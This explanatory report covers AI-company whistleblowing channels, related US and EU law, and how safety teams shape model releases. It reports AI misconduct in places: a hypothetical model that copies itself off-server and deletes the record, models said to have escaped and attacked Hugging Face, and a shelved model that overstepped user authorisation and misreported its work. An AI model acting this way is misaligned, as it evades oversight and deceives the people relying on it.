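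But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" of whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same officer interprets the framework and receives reports of noncompliance. Her complaint could therefore go to the person who had accepted the test. It would also go to a director if it counted as a complaint about that person's conduct, but whether it counts is open to interpretation.

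She might do better to criticise the test while colleagues are reviewing a draft Risk Report. Anthropic invites internal feedback on the draft and must pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the directors. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, so others could check her claim. But directors and trustees normally receive these papers only after executives have approved the report, and Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. They might not read her criticism until customers were already using the model.

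### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know less about the other companies' channels. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, xAI said it had an unpublished policy that covered only violations of law. That policy would cover the faulty test only if the test broke a law. The company accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.

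Google DeepMind gave much fuller answers. It said its policies covered breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns where no specific rule was broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements about what its models can do. OpenAI did not list that last subject as one its own policy covered at the time. However, the public document Google DeepMind cited was Google's general code of conduct, and the detailed policies were internal. A researcher there could probably report the faulty test, but outsiders can't see what would happen to the report.

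Meta did not take part in that survey but answered the next one. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described the quality of Meta's written policy as reasonable but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. Staff deciding whether to trust a channel are likely to pay more attention to a case like hers than to the policy's wording.

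AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish these policies. Its founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish theirs.

### How outsiders have rated the policies

AIWI assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy against the EU's whistleblowing directive and against principles from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. Scholars and lawyers who specialise in whistleblowing reviewed the assessment and objected that OpenAI's legal team, whose duty is to protect the company, controlled the process. They also found no sign of board oversight, no firm commitment to tell people who raised concerns anything, and no explanation of who could learn their identities.

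Under that policy, which was only three pages long, OpenAI sent concerns about product launches and research plans back to the teams responsible for them, and decided case by case whether to give any feedback to the person who raised them. In the example, the researcher's concern would probably have gone back to the head of testing.

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) identified three main improvements: a central role for the Compliance team, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for replying to reporters. The deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct, so they would not help somebody with a safety concern. AIWI judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the new policy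 the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

The effect of the criticism is hard to judge. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the assessment. The new version refers staff to a recent California law, which may have prompted some of the changes.

AIWI still found no way to appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee and no clear evidence that Compliance is independent of executives. It also warned that courts may not enforce a company's promise not to retaliate beyond what the law already requires, because most American technology workers are employed at will.

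The Future of Life Institute uses a longer checklist and gives marks out of ten. These are its scores from November 2025, before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own.

| What the institute scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
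| How the company investigates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies did well on inviting reports but badly on handling them. In the detailed scores from the Future of Life Institute (2025), all five companies received zero for offering a right to appeal, confirming receipt within seven days and measuring whether the system works. Some of those zeros may reflect missing written policies rather than missing practices, because the institute cannot observe an investigation.

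The two assessors also sometimes disagree. By July 2026 the institute had raised Meta's score for provisions specific to AI safety from 0 to 8 and lowered OpenAI's from 7 to 6, although AIWI had praised OpenAI's new policy in the meantime. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement, but later that month AIWI listed Google DeepMind among the companies that had published nothing or only fragments. Google had shown more than before, but not enough for an outsider to judge the whole procedure.

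### Has a report ever changed a decision?

No AI company regularly publishes how many reports it receives through its internal channel, how many it upholds or what it changes as a result. There is no public record of such a report stopping or delaying a release or correcting a test. This may have happened without becoming public, since a company has little reason to publicize a near miss and the person who raised the concern usually has good reason to stay quiet.

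AIWI treats publication of the policy as a first level of transparency. At the second, a company would publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, how often reporters suffered retaliation, and how satisfied they were with the process. Anthropic has come closest to the second level. It has committed to monitoring its system and, according to AIWI, informally shared some information about the system's use in a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It has not committed to publishing such information regularly.

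These figures would be useful but ambiguous. A company that received no reports in a year might have no problems, or its staff might not trust the channel. A high share of anonymous reports could mean that the technology works or that people are afraid. The most informative record would describe each concern, the reply and any change to the decision, with sensitive details removed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something close to this when a dissenting engineer asks it to publish the file.

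Leaks to the press give some indirect evidence. AIWI counted sixteen cases in roughly the year to February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Some of these insiders may have tried the internal channel first and found it useless, while others may never have considered it. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, observed that almost all of them had tried an official channel before going to the media, though journalists mostly meet the people for whom that channel failed.

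Reporting internally may also be riskier than it looks. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95% of those in the SEC's documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who did not, but the groups are different, so the true ratio could be quite different. It is still plausible that reporting internally raises the risk, because managers can only retaliate for reports they know about.

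### When leaders change the rule

Before February 2026 the researcher at Anthropic would have had a stronger case. Under its safety framework, the company had pledged not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If the faulty test had hidden the need for a safeguard, releasing the model without that safeguard would arguably have broken the framework, and she could have reported a breach. On 24 February Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the framework as RSP 3.0 and dropped the unconditional pledge.

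Anthropic's reason is the familiar argument against slowing down alone. The old pledge applied regardless of what the company's rivals did, and Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, it would lose the ability to do safety research while less careful developers set the pace of AI development. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The new framework separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also commits to delaying in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay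 until its own are at least as good. Anthropic added in April that it might also pause in other circumstances.

Neither commitment would necessarily help the researcher. Anthropic defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, not by its usefulness to someone building a weapon. The company still plans extra protection for models that could help create new biological weapons, but a model could reach that level without triggering either commitment. She would then have no firm promise of delay to invoke.

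In its July index, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

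Anthropic's board can approve changes to the framework after consulting the trust, so a researcher who thought the rewrite reckless could not have reported it as noncompliance. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July, and staff could hold the company only to the version in force at the time. Anthropic can fairly reply that openly rewriting a rule before it becomes hard to follow is more honest than keeping it and breaking it later.

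The revised framework also contains some rules that staff can hold executives to. When executives justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals would impose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees a power to block that they did not have under the 2024 version. An employee who saw executives rely on the argument without seeking approval could report a breach. Any dispute would probably be over whether the argument had played "a major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the first judgement on what the framework means.

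OpenAI's policy is broader. It lets a researcher raise a good-faith concern about a decision that breaks no law or company rule if she thinks it could harm people. Compliance will then ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If the chief executive knew about the risk and accepted it, the answer may well be yes. OpenAI tells staff that when leaders have decided in good faith after proper debate, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

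Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review will cover procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that executives had invited the researcher's criticism, approved the Risk Report and sent both to the board, without considering whether the model was safe to release.

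## What does the law protect when an employee goes outside?

An employee who loses the argument inside a company can take it to a regulator, independent experts or the press. Her contract usually forbids her to share confidential information, and an at-will employer can dismiss her for doing so. She therefore depends on statutes that make exceptions for whistleblowing, but Congress has mostly written these for one sector at a time and has written none for AI. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists statutes covering nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989 and then airlines.

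Most of the laws that cover private companies protect reports of illegal acts. These laws suit an accountant who finds false invoices, because fraud is a crime. But a safety researcher may find that a model deceives its testers, which could be far more dangerous without breaking any law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, used OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. They wrote that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government body. A federal statute protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when government employees make them.

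### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former AI company employees made the same complaint in June 2024, a few weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of them signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they called on companies to accept four principles:

1. A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that someone has already earned.
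2. It should offer current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It should also let them raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

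The fourth principle is the most contentious, mainly because employees who publish internal documents could give rivals a company's trade secrets or show attackers how to get round its safeguards. The signatories partly anticipated this objection. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguished trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage.

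The distinction works well for some disclosures. For example, an employee can reveal that a model helped testers plan an attack in 9 of 40 trials without publishing the prompts they used. It works less well when publishing the evidence of a danger would be dangerous, or when outsiders cannot judge a claim without knowing how the company trained the model. The employee would also have to decide for herself that other processes had failed, and her employer would probably disagree.

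The objection is much weaker when an employee tells a regulator, who can keep a secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That wording does not seem to cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

The letter asked companies for promises, which they could refuse to make or later withdraw. Legislators have since turned some of its requests into rights that employees can enforce in court.

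### What the statutes cover

| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Only a catastrophic risk | The state Attorney General and federal authorities |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Public bodies |
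| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | No, there must be a suspected breach of EU law | Public authorities and, on conditions, the public |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

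#### California

California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

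The law gives special protection to warnings about danger from a "covered employee", which FindLaw's copy of the state Labor Code defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The code defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

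LawAI pointed out that these conditions exclude a cyberattack directed by a human, whatever its scale, and that hundreds of deaths at different times might not count as a single incident. Nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read "covered employee", which could include anyone who works on information security or only the few people who study catastrophic risk. The term excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that legislators narrowed the protections from earlier drafts and cut the largest fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

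SB 53 also helps employees outside its definition of who is covered. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, and SB 53 created new duties whose violation employees can report. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected if she tells the Attorney General she suspects her company is ignoring its own framework. LawAI thinks SB 53's main success is that it widened what employees can report.

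An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a danger or a violation, so the law can protect her even if she turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal process, where they need only report in good faith. According to FindLaw's text, the company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so the monthly update goes beyond that policy for concerns that are grave enough.

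LawAI noticed that the two tests leave a gap. An employee could use the anonymous process in good faith, lose her anonymity, and then have no claim under this section because her belief was not reasonable.

#### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover dangers as well as crimes. New York's protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which LawAI notes can mean significant harm to a single person. She must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as imminent danger. Illinois adopted similar wording in amendments that took effect in January 2025, but requires only a good-faith belief. These laws can therefore protect a researcher in Manhattan or Chicago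 who reports many dangers that fall below California's threshold, but most of the leading American developers are based in California.

In the EU, protection depends on reporting a breach of law, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. Article 87 applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger can be a breach. Since November 2025, insiders have been able to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an online tool run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The directive's protection against retaliation has covered reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026.

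Under the EU's whistleblower directive, employees can report to an authority without first telling their company. Anyone can use the AI Office's reporting tool, including a researcher in San Francisco. But the directive works through the national laws of EU members, so it would probably give her little protection if an American company dismissed her from an American job.

### The federal bill and the fight over state law

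Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI, as well as violations of federal law and security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model. A dismissed employee would complain to the Department of Labor and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay, and damages including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

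Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill could leave out contract evaluators who test companies' models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The bill also offers no financial reward for reporting.

The bill was still pending in Congress in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

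Congress could also reduce employees' existing protection by overriding state AI laws, a step known as preemption. A discussion draft of June 2026 would have placed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The trade group for large technology companies argues that one set of national rules is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones. A coalition warned in a December 2025 letter, on the website of Transparency International U.S. (2025), that preemption would remove critical protections for AI whistleblowers, including the states' safety standards.

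Congress could weaken California's ban on retaliation without changing its text, because the ban protects most employees only when they report violations of law. If Congress removed the duty to follow a published safety framework, those employees would lose their protection for reporting that their company had broken it.

At the start of December 2026 no federal statute had displaced these state laws. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, outlined a new version that would set a minimum standard and let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).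 In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", though its Republican author plans to bring it back.

### Reports to the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 already limits what an AI company can put in its contracts. It forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of a contract even if the company never used it against anyone. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with clients.

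In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had asked the regulator to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to rewards. They also said the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the regulator. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit papers. There is no public record that the regulator brought a case or cleared the company, but this shows little either way because the regulator rarely announces that it has closed an investigation.

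This route covers deception of investors, such as a claim that a safeguard works when staff know it has failed, but does not cover danger as such. Anthropic's stock market listing strengthened its employees' position here. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of the regulator's rules. That Act also covers internal reports. OpenAI's staff would normally have to report to the regulator to gain federal protection from retaliation, because the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the other main statute, the Dodd-Frank Act, protects only people who have reported to it.

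### One set of test results, three recipients

Suppose a researcher at a large AI developer in San Francisco works on alignment, the study of whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. In 6 of 300 test runs, a new model copies itself to an outside server and deletes the record. She believes an escaped copy could carry out cyberattacks costing billions of dollars. Her managers disagree and plan to release the model in three weeks. She knows of no law that the release would break.

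She first sends the results to California's Attorney General. Her job is to assess this kind of risk, so she is very probably a covered employee, and SB 53 protects the report if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic. The company may argue that six runs in a test environment are far from enough to show a billion dollars of damage.

A month later the company dismisses her and calls it a reorganisation. In court she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, which is much easier than showing that it was the main reason. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can seek damages, legal fees and a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant the order, the judge must consider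 whether refusing it would frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force if the company appeals. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, so her lawsuit is the bigger threat to the company, especially if she lost valuable unvested shares.

None of this delays the release. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken a law, and that the state office receiving incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course.

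Suppose she still has her job three weeks after the report, has heard nothing, and sends the same logs to an independent organisation that evaluates models. The evaluator may understand them better than any official. But unless the company has authorised her to share them, she has probably lost her protection, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among its recipients. The federal bill does not list them either. The company can dismiss her for breaching confidentiality. If she sues, claiming that she was dismissed for her report to the Attorney General, the company can cite the breach as its legitimate reason. She would need evidence that this was a pretext, for example that colleagues who had shared similar data kept their jobs. SB 53 also does not protect the evaluator's staff if they pass on her warning and lose the company's business.

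Finally she gives the logs to a journalist. None of the American statutes in the table protects that disclosure. California's shield law lets the journalist refuse to name her, but it doesn't stop the company from searching its own access records. The company could dismiss her and sue for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets, and the immunity in the 2016 Act does not cover disclosures to the press.

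She would be better protected if she worked in Paris or Dublin. The EU directive protects a person who goes public after reporting a suspected breach to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, normally three months. It also protects someone who goes public with reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, which could apply to a release three weeks away. If she showed that she had made a protected disclosure and then suffered harm, her employer would have to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons.

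American legislators have a reason to prefer that employees report to officials rather than journalists, given the risk to trade secrets and security. But this makes sense only if officials can understand a technical warning and act on it before the release. LawAI urged California to give the Attorney General and the incident office access to specialists, which suggests it was not confident they could.

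### Enforcement so far

SB 53's whistleblower section took effect in January 2026, and there is no public record of a court ruling on a retaliation claim under it. The law exempts employees' reports from public-records requests, but from 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year.

California has meanwhile shown that it will use laws much older than SB 53 to sue over dangerous conduct. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, brought under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it missed or ignored signs of their escape in the weeks before. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles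 out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The court has not yet ruled on those claims. If it accepts that reckless testing can be a public nuisance, the Attorney General will have firmer grounds to act on a warning like the researcher's, and employees outside the safety team could more easily argue that such testing breaks the law. But the state sued four months after the attack, when OpenAI had already made the incident public.

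## Do internal safety teams hold power or lend credibility?

Regulators and courts usually act after a model is out, so the safety staff who test it beforehand have the best chance of stopping a dangerous release. At OpenAI and Anthropic, these staff collect the evidence and advise on what it means, but executives decide whether to release the model.

### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

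OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

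A decision takes up to five steps:

1. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains.
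4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or a person he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The advisory group sees the evidence in time, but it cannot block a decision. Executives appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. They can also decide without it, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". If they reject its advice, the group has no formal appeal. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But when OpenAI made that committee independent in 2024, it assigned company leaders to brief the committee on safety tests, so the committee could hear the advisory group's objections from the same executives who overruled it.

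Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. A researcher could use this right to learn that executives had rejected the group's advice.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the July 2026 version, divides the work differently.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers evidence | Staff who test models and safeguards | Staff who draft the Risk Report |
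| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Employees who comment on the draft |
| Decides | The chief executive or his designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overrule | The board, and its safety committee on releases | The board; the trust must also approve a case that relies largely on rivals' behaviour |
| Can advisers appeal? | Only indirectly, if the board or committee reviews the decision | Only indirectly, because the board and trust receive their comments |

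At Anthropic, the executive in charge of the safety framework shares in the final decision, while OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. Anthropic's safety function therefore has more power, but this doesn't necessarily empower an internal minority, since Jared Kaplan, who held the post in late 2025, is a co-founder.

OpenAI's executives also make the final decision on changes to their framework, after hearing the advisory group's recommendation. The company had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Its April 2025 revision allowed it to release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025), which found safety experts split over the changes. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if its executives judge that it has met three conditions: the change would not meaningfully increase the overall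 risk, the company announces it, and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival.

### The teams OpenAI closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

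*Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received its 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Five US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. The company replied that the commitment had always applied to safety work across the whole company, not to a single team. That interpretation made the promise much harder to check, because OpenAI could decide which work counted as safety.

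The original promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the team's share of OpenAI's computing power could shrink even if the team received everything it was promised. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, of which 20 were promised to the team. If the company had 1,000 units three years later, those 20 would be 2% of the total.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches human abilities. Brundage wrote that neither was ready and that he wanted to publish with fewer constraints. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Achiam had left the company by August.

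In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group for two years, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the change would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics said that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

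A month later the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). The newspaper dated the change to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

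TNW's and OpenAI's accounts overlap a good deal. TNW noted in an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that nobody disputed the basic arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams each take charge of one kind of risk. No one appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, stayed to work on AI that improves itself. The remaining dispute is over whether the specialists still form a team. TNW thought that no single team still had a view of all the risks, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

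OpenAI would not have broken its own framework by splitting up the Preparedness team. The first draft of the framework gave the team specific duties, including testing, forecasting and regular reports to the advisory group. The 2025 version describes the advisory group's duties without mentioning a Preparedness team. An employee who thought the split was dangerous could have complained about it, but could not have claimed that OpenAI had broken a promise to keep the team.

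Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. Specialists who sit with the engineers can spot faults earlier and help fix them, whereas a central team's warnings can go unread. But a researcher whose manager is also responsible for finishing the model will find it harder to insist on a delay. OpenAI's reorganisations may have made safety staff more useful but less independent. They also show that executives can rearrange these teams without the teams' consent.

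### When safety findings held back a product

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of the framework. *The Washington Post* reported that the company squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date leaders had already chosen, and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. The tests found no reason to stop the release, so nobody learned whether leaders would have delayed it.

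On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also stopped many research jobs until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that this work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

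These measures took money and time, so OpenAI did more than listen politely. They delayed Astra but did not stop it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before it had such a model, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

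TNW pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision. The safety staff may have demanded the pause, but executives may equally have wanted it themselves after the Hugging Face attack, which had led members of Congress to demand answers.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company's annual developer conference, where it has often launched products, was the next day. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Greek news site Reporter.gr retold in *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help.

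Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. The new model was less lazy, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honesty (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

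Safety findings evidently mattered here, and OpenAI gave something up, but it is less clear that anyone constrained its leaders. Jain presented the reasons in public, but no public account identifies who first objected, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or who made the final decision. No public account describes an executive who wanted to go ahead, either. Leaders had intended to release the model, so the results probably changed their plan. They may have changed it willingly once they saw the evidence, in which case the safety staff informed the decision without constraining it.

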